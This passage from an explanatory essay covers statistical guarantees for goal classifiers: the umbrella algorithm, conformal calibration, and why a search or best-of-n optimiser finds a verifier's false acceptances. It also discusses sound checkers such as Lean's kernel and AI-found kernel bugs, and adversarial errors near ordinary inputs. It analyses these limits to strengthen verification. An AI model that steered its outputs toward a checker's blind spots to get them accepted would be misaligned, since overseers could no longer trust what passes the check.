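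Holding back half of the 60 leaves 30 for calibration. With δ at 10%, the formula allows an α as low as 7.4%, but the threshold would then be the highest of the 30 scores and the classifier would raise many false alarms. Tong and colleagues considered a user who wants false alarms in no more than 40% of the cases without a mass killing. For their best model, the smallest α that met this condition was about 21%. The formula gives the same figure when three of the 30 calibration cases score above the threshold. The error rate in the sample is then 10%, but the user can only be 90% confident that the true rate is below 21%.

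### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, covers only the average over new failures drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. It does not cover any single outcome or any particular kind of failure. Suppose 2% of bad burritos are poisoned and the rest are merely cold. A classifier that accepts every poisoned burrito and 3% of the cold ones has a false-acceptance rate of 4.9%, within a limit of 5%.

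The user could treat poisoned burritos as a separate class with a stricter limit. Tong and colleagues outlined such an extension for diseases of different severity, and the software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) implements one for several classes ranked by importance. Each class gets its own α and δ, and the package limits how often it assigns a case to a less serious class than its true one. But each class needs its own calibration set, so for an α of 5%, the user would need at least 59 poisoned burritos.

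The guarantee also doesn't limit misses. If the model gave every outcome a random score, a threshold at the 99th of 100 calibration scores would accept about 2% of failures and 2% of successes. The false-acceptance rate would be within the limit, but the accepted burritos would be no better than a random selection. Something similar happened when Tong and colleagues compared three models on repeated random splits of the neuroblastoma data, with α and δ set at 10%.

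| Model | Average false-acceptance rate | Splits in which the measured rate exceeded 10% | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 4.5% | 7% | 6% |
| Random forest | 5.1% | 11% | 13% |
| Naive Bayes | 1.9% | 4% | 76% |

The random forest's 11% rate doesn't contradict the guarantee. Each test set contained only about 44 high-risk cases, so the measured rate could exceed 10% even when the true rate didn't. Naive Bayes, which treats every measurement as independent, had the lowest false-acceptance rate but rejected three-quarters of the cases it should have accepted.

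The training data, unlike the calibration data, can come from anywhere. A builder may add the random artificial failures that help give the accepted region an upper limit, and the guarantee for real failures still holds as long as the calibration set contains only real failures. If the calibration set is also 1% artificial, the guarantee applies to the mixture, so the classifier could accept every artificial failure and still meet a 5% limit on false positives.

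The algorithm requires independent draws from one distribution. Tong and colleagues call this the "requirement of sample homogeneity" and list it as a limitation, and they planned to extend the algorithm to dependent data. Others have since studied Neyman-Pearson classifiers for mislabelled examples, for changing distributions and for cases where the classifier may withhold a verdict.

The builder must also make the choices in advance. People often train several models and keep the one with the fewest misses. The guarantee holds for each model separately, but this selection favours models whose thresholds happen to be too low. A simple remedy is to divide δ by the number of models. With ten models and an α of 5%, the minimum size of the calibration set rises from 59 to 104.

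The same applies to α and δ. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, point out that in a closely related method the user has to fix both levels before seeing the calibration data. In the mass-killing example, the 21% came from comparing results at different ranks. Dividing δ among all 30 ranks is a cautious way to allow for this, and it raises the figure to about 33%.

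### Older guarantees and smaller samples

Earlier methods also limited the error, but they needed far more data or gave a weaker guarantee. Rigollet and Tong describe methods by Cannon and colleagues (2002) and Scott and Nowak (2005) that searched a family of classifiers for the one with the fewest misses in the sample, while allowing a sample false-acceptance rate slightly above α. With high probability, the true rate was below α plus a small amount, but it could still exceed α.

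Rigollet and Tong wanted the true rate to stay below α itself, so they made the limit on the sample stricter:

highest permitted error in the sample = α − κ/√n.

κ (kappa) depends on δ, the loss function, and the number of simple classifiers that the method combines. With two simple classifiers, the hinge loss (a common loss function), and α and δ at 5%, κ is about 11.8. The permitted error is then negative until n reaches roughly 56,000, whereas the umbrella algorithm needs an n of only 59. The margin is so large because the method fits the whole classifier to the same failures that it uses to check the error, so the theorem must cover every combination the method might choose. The umbrella algorithm only sets one threshold, using failures that weren't used to fit the model.

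In return, Rigollet and Tong can also show that misses are close to the minimum, provided both errors are measured with a smoother loss function. They prove that this can fail for the actual error rates. For some distributions and simple classifiers, any combination with a false-acceptance rate strictly below α has a miss rate at least α higher than the best combination's, however much data the builder has. Tong and colleagues explain that the umbrella algorithm cannot guarantee near-minimum misses without assumptions about the data.

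Assumptions about how the data are distributed can also reduce the number of failures needed. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, assume that both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread and calculate the threshold from that model, so their method has no minimum number of failures. They also propose a way to choose how many failures to hold back, instead of always holding back half, and find that it reduces misses.

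*Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* uses every failure both to train the model and to set the threshold. In one example with 50 failures, 50 successes, α at 5% and δ at 10%, the umbrella algorithm needs 45 failures for calibration, which leaves five for training. A simulation compared it with two methods that assume normal distributions.

| Method | Average false-acceptance rate | Misses |
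|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm with 45 calibration failures | 2.2% | 61% |
| Normal model with separate calibration data | 0.4% | 76% |
| Normal model without splitting | 3.1% | 45% |

The ideal rule for these distributions would miss 33%. The simulated data were normal, which favours the last two methods, but the non-splitting method also controlled errors on spam emails whose measurements were far from normal.

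For a very small α, though, the threshold depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal model fitted to 50 failures can produce a threshold for an α of one in a million, but 50 failures are too few to check whether the real distribution has that shape so far from its centre.

*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* makes weaker assumptions but covers only classifiers that add up weighted measurements. If a program chooses the weights and the threshold on the same data, it tends to pick a combination whose error is low in that sample partly by luck, so the true error is above the target on average. For large sample sizes n, this bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3).

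The proposed correction repeatedly splits the data in half and fits a classifier to each half. It compares the threshold from one half with the threshold that the same weights would need on the other. The average difference shows how large the bias is at half the sample size, and multiplying it by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, gives an estimate for the full sample. The builder adjusts the threshold by that amount. The correction uses all the data, but its theory describes what happens as the sample grows, whereas the umbrella algorithm's guarantee is exact for any sample size.

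### Why adjusting the costs isn't enough

If the distributions are known, a user can get the same classifier by limiting false acceptances or by choosing the right weight for each type of error. With a finite sample, the builder has to choose the weights from the data, which again can leave no margin for sampling error. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, raised the weight on false acceptances until the classifier accepted no more than 10% of held-back failures. They repeated this 200 times for each of 12 combinations of model and data. The true false-acceptance rate exceeded 10% in 0% to 82.5% of the runs, depending on the combination. With the umbrella algorithm and δ set to 10%, the highest figure was 11%, which is within chance variation of δ for 200 runs.

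Li and colleagues also show how to convert an umbrella threshold into a ratio of how bad the two kinds of error are. Suppose the score is the model's estimate of the probability that an outcome is a success, and the algorithm sets the threshold at 0.9. A user who accepts only outcomes above 0.9 is acting as if a false acceptance were nine times as bad as a miss. For a threshold of t, the ratio is t/(1 − t). A user who can't say how much worse it is to accept a poisoned burrito than to miss a good one could choose α first and then check whether the implied ratio seems reasonable.

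### The same ranking in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction methods use ranked calibration scores to add error guarantees to a model's predictions. The method that left Jackson Pollock's paintings without a label is one of them, although it ranks the scores of successes and so limits misses. The standard version limits the average error rate over all possible calibration sets. With 100 failures and α at 5%, the threshold would be the 96th score. The average false-acceptance rate would be just under 5%, but 44% of calibration sets would give a classifier that exceeds the limit.

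*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a guarantee on the average error rate doesn't ensure that a particular calibration set gives a rate close to the target. If there are no ties, the rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, which also gives the averages in the table of ranks. Liu and colleagues consider the stronger, high-probability guarantee more suitable when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

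A version of conformal prediction that Vladimir Vovk published in 2012 provides this stronger guarantee. In Coppola and Mazo's restatement of his theorem, the formula for δ is the same binomial sum as v(k), so the umbrella algorithm amounts to this kind of conformal calibration with failures as the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes the connection in the other direction, using Neyman-Pearson theory to show that, among methods with a valid guarantee on average, the one with the most efficient prediction sets is a conformal method.

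Coppola and Mazo warn that people often misread the stronger guarantee. It concerns how often the whole procedure succeeds, and a procedure can succeed by giving trivial answers. Some engineers had wrongly used it to certify that a control system rarely enters an unsafe state.

The umbrella algorithm can do this as well. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0 for "bad" and 1 for "good", and wrongly scores 6% of failures as 1. The builder sets α and δ at 5% and uses 59 calibration failures, so the threshold is their highest score. In 97.4% of calibration sets, at least one failure scores 1. The threshold is then 1, and the classifier rejects everything because no outcome can score higher. In the other 2.6%, every calibration failure scores 0, and the classifier accepts everything that scores 1, including 6% of failures. The classifier therefore exceeds the limit in only 2.6% of cases, which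 is within the 5% that δ allows, but those are the only cases in which it accepts anything. A user whose classifier accepts some outcomes therefore can't conclude that it has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

For an existing classifier with a fixed threshold, Coppola and Mazo recommend an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. For example, if the classifier rejects all of 59 new failures, the 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance rate is about 5%. The 95% also describes how often the method is right, but the method doesn't rely on trivial classifiers to reach that rate.

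*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the guarantee to failures that do different amounts of harm. In its medical example, missing a stroke on a brain scan counts as a loss of 100 and the least serious mistake as 0.1. The builder calculates an upper confidence limit on the average loss for each possible setting, then chooses the least strict setting at which the limit is below α and stays below it at every stricter setting. Bates and colleagues trace the idea to tolerance regions, which statisticians developed in the 1940s to contain a given share of a population with high probability.

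When every error counts the same, the recommended method is the exact binomial calculation. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and more general, but with α and δ both at 5%, it would need about 600 failed outcomes in the calibration set, even if the classifier rejected all of them.

A user could assign unequal losses, such as 1 for accepting a poisoned burrito and 0.01 for accepting a cold one, and limit the average loss per bad burrito to 0.001. If 2% of bad burritos are poisoned, the classifier can accept at most 5% of the poisoned ones. If only 0.05% are poisoned, it can accept all of them and still meet the limit.

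## Why a low error rate does not limit the errors a search finds

Suppose a kitchen robot makes only the mistakes that ordinary cooks make. Its bad burritos are cold or badly filled, and they come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. The robot simulates many burritos, runs the classifier on each and serves one that the classifier accepts. The false-positive guarantee applies to the burritos it simulates, but not to those it serves, because it uses the classifier's verdicts to choose them.

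### Three hundred failures

If the true false-acceptance rate is exactly 1%, the classifier rejects one bad burrito with probability 0.99 and all of 300 independent ones with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore 50% after 69 bad burritos and 95% after 300.

The same calculation gave the minimum size of the calibration set, which is 299 failures for an α of 1% and a δ of 5%. So if a classifier only just meets the limit, a search that goes through as many failures as the builder labelled will probably find at least one false acceptance.

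The umbrella algorithm usually sets a stricter threshold than α requires, but this gives limited protection against a search. With 299 calibration failures, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and the average false-acceptance rate is 0.33%. Suppose the robot then proposes 299 bad burritos whose scores come from the same distribution. If there are no ties, the highest of the 598 scores is equally likely to be in either group, so the classifier has a 50% chance of accepting at least one of the robot's failures. For m failures the chance is m/(m + 299), which reaches 95% at m = 5,681, a small number for a computer to search.

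These figures assume independent proposals. If the robot proposes 300 tiny variations on one bad burrito, the classifier will probably classify them all the same way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the expected number of false acceptances is still 3, but most such searches would find none and a few would find hundreds.

### Rare successes

If the robot serves only one burrito, the user wants to know how likely that burrito is to be bad. That requires knowing the share of accepted outcomes that are failures, but α limits the share of failures that the classifier accepts.

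A classifier's false-positive rate can be very different from the share of its accepted proposals that are failures. Suppose only 1 proposal in 10,000 is a success, and the classifier accepts 80% of successes and 1% of failures. A million proposals contain 100 successes, of which it accepts 80, and 999,900 failures, of which it accepts 9,999. Failures therefore make up 99.2% of what it accepts.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the general formula to study language models that generate answers until a verifier accepts one:

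share of successes among accepted outcomes = Tπ ÷ [Tπ + F(1 − π)],

where π is the share of successes among proposals, T is the share of successes that the classifier accepts, and F is the false-acceptance rate. The average number of proposals per acceptance is 1 divided by the expression in brackets. With T at 80% and F at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Successes among proposals | Failures among accepted outcomes | Average proposals per acceptance |
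|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.2% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.2% | 99 |

In the last row, about one in 10,000 proposals is a real success, but the classifier accepts something after about 99 proposals, so the search usually ends long before the robot proposes a good burrito.

The share of failures that a classifier accepts is the right number when the classifier doesn't affect which inputs it receives. If a clinic screens 10,000 people who have a disease and its test wrongly clears 1% of them, it sends 100 patients home untreated. A user whose system searches for an acceptable outcome needs to know the share of accepted outcomes that are failures. If one accepted failure would be a disaster, the user also needs to know the chance that the classifier will accept at least one failure among all the outcomes the system will ever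 try.

Neyman-Pearson methods limit the share of failures that the classifier accepts because a builder can do so without knowing how often the system will propose a success. That frequency depends on the system's skill and the task's difficulty, so the same classifier can be quite reliable on an easy task and nearly useless on a hard one.

Searching for longer doesn't solve the problem. As Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out, generating more candidates cannot lower the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong one, so accuracy has a ceiling whatever the computing budget. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N independent proposals and picks at random among those the verifier accepts. If s is the probability that the verifier accepts a proposal,

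probability of ending with a success = (share of successes among accepted outcomes) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

A larger N makes it more likely that the system finds something acceptable, but the first factor stays the same.

A small trial can hide the limit that false acceptances place on the success rate, so a classifier that looks perfect in a short search can still be the main source of failures in a long one. Suppose 1 proposal in 10 is a success and the classifier has the same error rates as before. With five proposals, the system ends with a success 33.5% of the time, compared with 34.1% if the classifier made no false acceptances. With 100 proposals, the figures are 90% and almost 100%. Iyengar proves that the gap is at most the number of proposals times the false-acceptance rate, which keeps it small in short searches.

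The user could demand a lower α. If only 1 proposal in 10,000 is a success and the classifier accepts 80% of successes, it can accept only about 4 of every million failures if failures are to stay below 5% of accepted outcomes. To guarantee that rate with δ at 5%, the builder would need around 710,000 examples of failures for calibration.

A stricter threshold also rejects more successes. In the earlier example with two bell curves, where failures have mean 0 and successes have mean 2, the threshold would have to rise to 6.9. The system would then go through about 20 billion proposals for each one the classifier accepted.

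For some classifiers, no threshold is strict enough. Dorner and colleagues show that as the threshold rises, the share of successes among accepted outcomes approaches a limit that depends on π and on how much more common the very highest scores are among successes than among failures. In the first bell-curve example, where failures are narrowly spread, that ratio grows without bound, so the share approaches 100%. When the failures have a standard deviation of 3, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 3.85. If 1 proposal in 10,000 is a success, even the best-scoring proposals include about 2,600 failures for every success.

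### A bound for any optimiser

So far the system has taken whatever the classifier accepts, but it could also favour some accepted outcomes over others. A simple inequality covers every such strategy. With p0(x) again as the probability of outcome x among failures, let q(x) be the probability that the optimiser delivers x. Suppose that no failure is more than w times as probable under the optimiser as in calibration, so q(x) ≤ w × p0(x). Adding up over all the failures that the classifier accepts gives

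probability of delivering an accepted failure = Σ q(x) ≤ w × Σ p0(x) ≤ wα.

The last step holds because p0(x), summed over accepted failures, is the false-acceptance rate, which is at most α. If α is 1% and w is 10, the optimiser delivers an accepted failure at most 10% of the time.

The proof holds however the optimiser works, even if it knows exactly how the classifier works. δ doesn't change either, because if the classifier meets its limit, the inequality holds for every optimiser with that w at once. But if an optimiser can produce a failure that had zero probability in calibration, no finite w exists.

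A common way to optimise, called best-of-n, is to draw n proposals and keep the one with the highest score. A particular x can win only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. So w is at most n, and the bound becomes nα. When n reaches 1/α, which is 100 proposals for an α of 1%, the bound is 100% and no longer limits anything.

This requires many labelled failures. With δ at 5%, the calibration set needs about 3/α failures, so the builder has to label about three failures for every proposal the optimiser considers before the bound is informative. To keep the final probability below 10%, the builder needs about thirty per proposal. A best-of-a-million search would need 30 million labelled failures to meet that target.

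Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, give the exact density ratio when there are no ties. It is

n × (share of ordinary outputs that score no higher than x)^(n − 1).

When n is 100, best-of-n makes an output that scores higher than 99% of ordinary outputs 37 times as common. An output at the 95th percentile becomes slightly rarer, and one in the middle almost never appears. Nearly all the probability moves to the top few percent of scores, which is also where a strict classifier's false acceptances are.

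Researchers who study best-of-n more often measure its drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio. The usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is an upper limit, not the exact value many papers had assumed. For n = 100 the formula gives only 3.6, although the bound nα is already 100% when α is 1%. The average can be small even when the ratio is very large for the outcomes that matter. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a limit for Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give increasing weight to large ratios. At the extreme end of the family, this limit becomes log n, which corresponds to a largest ratio of n.

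How close the real error comes to nα depends mainly on how many proposals are successes and whether those successes outscore the failures. The table shows the probability that best-of-n delivers an accepted failure when the false-acceptance rate is exactly 1%. The last column uses the two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Proposals | Bound nα | Every proposal is a failure | Half of the proposals are successes |
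|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | None | Over 99.9% | 0.04% |

If all n proposals are failures, the classifier accepts the best one whenever it would accept any of them. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − α)^n, which is almost nα when nα is small. An optimiser that keeps drawing until the classifier accepts a proposal reaches the bound wα exactly. Every outcome it delivers is an accepted failure, and each is 1/α times as common as in calibration. So w = 1/α, and both the bound and the true probability of an accepted failure are 100%.

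When half of the proposals are successes, the risk rises at first as the search examines more proposals, because one of ten may well be a high-scoring failure. It then falls, because the highest-scoring of 100 or 1,000 is nearly always a success. In this case, the bound greatly overstates the risk.

Beirami and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a model has two equally likely outputs and the score favours the good one. Best-of-n then returns the bad one with probability 1/2^n. The good output starts with probability 1/2, so its density ratio cannot exceed 2, however large n is.

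Common successes are not enough to prevent errors. Iyengar shows that as the number of proposals grows, the probability that best-of-n selects a success approaches the share of successes among the very highest scores. With the wide failures, that share is 79% when half of the proposals are successes, so the optimiser would still deliver failures 21% of the time no matter how long it searched.

Relying on the more favourable figures requires knowing how scores are distributed at the extreme top, where a calibration set contains few or no examples. The bound wα can be used without this knowledge, provided w is limited. Some designs limit w deliberately. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the best few percent of options instead of taking the best one.

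### Checkers that hold for every input

If α were zero, wα would be zero for any w, and the amount of searching wouldn't matter. Computer scientists call a verifier sound if it meets this standard. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines a sound verifier as one that rejects every incorrect solution to every problem. This definition doesn't depend on a distribution, so an optimiser can't undermine soundness by changing the distribution.

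Interactive proofs come close to this ideal. In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a claim by putting randomly chosen challenges to a prover, which may be a far more powerful program. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability below 2^−23, or about 1 in 8 million. Unlike an ordinary α, this probability depends on the verifier's random challenges and not on the source of the claims, so the bound holds for any false claim, however the prover found it. A prover that made 300 attempts, each with fresh challenges, would get a false claim accepted with a probability of at most about 1 in 28,000.

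Repetition also helps such a verifier, since two independent rounds of challenges would reduce the probability from 2^−23 to 2^−46. Rerunning a fixed classifier does not help, because it gives the same burrito the same verdict every time. Different classifiers often share their mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

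Misses don't need as strict a guarantee as false positives do. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a method called Self-Proving Models requires soundness against every prover, but measures how well the model convinces the verifier only on average over a distribution of inputs. A miss usually means one more attempt, so an average is enough unless the verifier rejects every correct solution the system can produce.

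However, learning a sound verifier from examples can involve many mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a learner that has a finite list of candidate verifiers and judges one piece of reasoning at a time. If the learner is allowed both to accept wrong steps and to reject correct ones, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, which gives roughly 10 mistakes for 1,024 candidates. If it must never accept a wrong step, then for some lists it can make one fewer mistake than the number of candidates, or 1,023 mistakes for a list of the same length.

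Suppose one of the candidate verifiers is correct. The learner can avoid every false acceptance by accepting a step only if all the remaining candidates accept it. Each time it wrongly rejects a good step, it learns that at least one candidate was mistaken and removes it. In the worst case it removes them one by one, which is where the larger number comes from. The guarantee depends on the correct verifier being on the list, and nobody can be sure of that for a concept like "good burrito".

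Mathematical proofs can be checked by a program that doesn't have to be learned from examples. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its kernel is a small program that checks that every step follows from the rules. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The number of earlier failed attempts didn't matter, because a search can only return a proof that the checker accepts, and a sound checker accepts only valid proofs.

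Even so, the program has to be as sound as the logic behind it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a cluster of bugs soon turned up in the kernel and in other proof checkers. The kernel presumably had a false-acceptance rate close to zero on ordinary proofs, but it still contained errors that a determined search could find. Breitner adds that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to.

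Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, which has a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent. The compiler or other software that con-leche needs to run could still have a bug, so the developers wrote a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur. The Riemann proof passed both versions, Lean's official kernel and several other independent checkers. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

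A proof checker can establish only the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be worse, because a search might find a valid proof of the wrong claim. Xena also discusses 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

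The Lean and Mathlib communities could use a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already examined, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof proves exactly that statement. No such statement exists for a burrito, so somebody would have to define, in terms a program can check, what makes one good and safe to eat. People train goal classifiers to avoid writing such a definition.

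## What the calibration data cannot show

A goal classifier learns what counts as success from labelled examples. Its calibration results can look perfect even when the scoring model has to extrapolate to outcomes the examples don't cover, or when wrong labels have taught it a different goal from the one the user had in mind.

### Inputs that nobody has seen

Suppose that neither class ever produces an outcome in some region R, so P0(R) = 0 and P1(R) = 0. Take a classifier that accepts a region A, and let it accept everything in R as well. Its new false-acceptance rate is at least P0(A) and at most

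P0(A) + P0(R) = P0(A),

so the rate stays the same. The share of successes that it accepts stays at P1(A) for the same reason, and the miss rate doesn't change either. The Neyman-Pearson method compares classifiers only by these two rates. It therefore has no preference between a classifier that accepts everything in R and one that rejects everything in R.

The scoring model decides instead, because it gives every outcome some score, including those in R. Suppose a simple model scores burritos by their temperature and the amount of botulinum toxin they contain:

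score = a × temperature + b × toxin.

No burrito in the data contains any toxin, so b has no effect on any score that the builder sees. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to the errors it causes, and b causes none, so it stays at its starting value. The classifier ignores poison if that value is zero, but a random starting value may well be positive, in which case an optimiser can raise a burrito's score by poisoning it. The umbrella algorithm sets the same threshold whatever the value of b, and its guarantee is equally valid.

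Neural networks also extrapolate in odd ways. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Every example lay exactly on one of the two surfaces. The network confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere.

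More data from the same source wouldn't help. Two worlds could be identical except that every outcome in R is a success in the first and a failure in the second. If no outcome from R ever turns up while the builder is collecting examples, the examples have the same distribution in both worlds, so any procedure for building a classifier accepts a given outcome in R with the same probability r in both. It misclassifies that outcome with probability 1 − r in the first world and r in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however many examples it has.

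Rejecting everything in R is sensible, because it only causes some misses in the first world. A conservative concept excludes unfamiliar outcomes in the same way. But the reason for rejecting them is the user's view of which mistake is worse, and the limit α doesn't enforce that view, since accepting R doesn't add to the false-positive rate that α limits. A builder who adds artificial failures in R is in effect choosing to assume the second world.

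For a poisoned burrito, the two worlds are the real one and one in which botulinum is a harmless seasoning. Five good burritos and five toxin-free failures would have the same labels in both. One labelled example containing botulinum would distinguish these worlds, but it would not distinguish a similar pair for ricin.

The umbrella algorithm randomly splits one collection of failures into halves for training and calibration, so the edge cases that Taylor and colleagues expect a training set to lack are usually missing from the calibration set too.

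A similar problem arises when the region's probability is tiny rather than zero. If one bad burrito in 10,000 contains botulinum, a calibration set of 3,000 bad burritos has a 74% chance of including none that do.

The argument also assumes that every outcome in R is either a success or a failure. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the alignment researcher describes "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a goal break down. His example from physics is the ether, a concept physicists eventually abandoned. Someone who asks for a burrito may never have decided whether a machine-made paste with the same taste and texture would count. In that case, there is no correct label for the classifier to learn until the user decides.

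### Accepted failures close to ordinary ones

An optimiser can find a mistake within the distribution that the calibration data came from. Gilmer and colleagues trained their network on 50 million points, tested it on 10 million from each sphere, and found no errors. If the inner sphere represents the failures, this result puts the false-acceptance rate below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

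They then searched for errors by starting from a random point on a sphere and moving it in small steps along the surface, each time in the direction that most increased the network's loss. Every point on the route could have come from the original distribution. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors with the same search.

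A simpler network can be almost perfect on random points and still be wrong in many directions. It multiplies the square of each of 500 coordinates by a weight and checks whether the total exceeds 1. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most of the weights were outside this range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimated that the network would misclassify far fewer than one random point in a billion. On a typical point, the errors from weights that are too high and too low nearly cancel out. An optimiser can avoid this cancellation by concentrating on a few coordinates whose weights are all too high or all too low.

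Gilmer and colleagues also calculated that in 2,000 dimensions, a model of this type could ignore 62% of the input and still make fewer than one mistake per billion inputs. A burrito classifier might likewise have a very low error rate while ignoring most of a burrito's properties.

With 50 million training examples, the simpler network did learn a perfect boundary. But when the researchers started another network with a perfect boundary and continued training it, errors appeared within 1,000 steps even as the average loss improved. Training rewarded better performance on typical points, even when this made the worst cases much worse.

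The nearby errors follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. An isoperimetric inequality identifies the shape with the smallest boundary for its size, which on a flat surface is the circle. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for normal distributions. Among all regions with a given probability, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the least probability within any given distance of it.

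Suppose failures follow a normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the classifier accepts one failure in a million. If the accepted failures form a half-space, its boundary is 4.75 standard deviations from the centre. Half of all failures lie on the boundary's side of the centre, so each is within 4.75 of an accepted failure. If the accepted failures form any other shape, at least half of all failures are still within that distance.

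The general formula is

median distance to an accepted failure ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(false-acceptance rate),

where σ is the standard deviation in each direction and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the distribution below it. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it does affect how far apart things usually are. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical failure is about √10,000 = 100 standard deviations from the centre, and two random failures are about 141 apart. A distance of 4.75 is under 5% of a failure's typical length.

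| False-acceptance rate | Median distance is at most | Share of typical length, 100 dimensions | Share of typical length, 10,000 dimensions | Share of typical length, 1 million dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 23% | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 48% | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 60% | 6.0% | 0.60% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 70% | 7.0% | 0.70% |

The distance to the accepted failures therefore grows very slowly as the classifier gets stricter. In 10,000 dimensions, a median distance of 10 standard deviations is only 10% of the typical length, yet it requires a false-acceptance rate of about 1 in 10^23.

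A random change to a failure would rarely get it accepted. If the boundary is flat, a random step of length 4.75 moves a failure only about 0.05 towards or away from it, because most of the movement is in other directions. If an optimiser instead moved every failure the same distance straight towards the boundary, the false-acceptance rate would rise from one in a million to one in two. A small change to each outcome can therefore produce a very large density ratio.

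### Does the geometry apply to real data?

The calculation assumes that failures spread equally in all 10,000 directions. If one direction has a standard deviation of 50 and the others keep a standard deviation of 1, the typical length rises only to 112. A classifier could then accept only failures at the far end of the wide direction. At a rate of one in a million, the median distance would be 238, so the theorem would no longer show that accepted failures must be close to ordinary ones.

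Gilmer and colleagues found something similar in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the images, but the average distance from an image to the region was 6.59. An ordinary neural network misclassified only 0.7% of the images, but the average distance to its errors was 1.3, so a classifier with about the same error rate could in principle have kept its errors much further away. They also constructed a region along a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It contained 0.01% of the images, yet the average distance to it was 0.084, so the error rate alone doesn't determine how close the errors are.

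In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed how to estimate the theoretical limit on robustness from samples instead of assuming a sphere or a normal distribution. On standard image datasets, the best models were usually much less robust than the limit allowed, so they concluded that this kind of geometry can't be the only reason for the errors.

Ford and colleagues avoided unknown distributions by adding normally distributed noise to individual images. The theorem applies exactly to these noisy copies because the researchers chose their distribution. For the five models they tested, a search from the noisy copies found errors at nearly the greatest distance the theorem allows for each model's error rate. The errors were close because the models still made some mistakes on noisy images, not because the boundary had an especially strange shape.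 This is good evidence about noisy copies of an image, but it doesn't establish the same limit for natural images or burritos.

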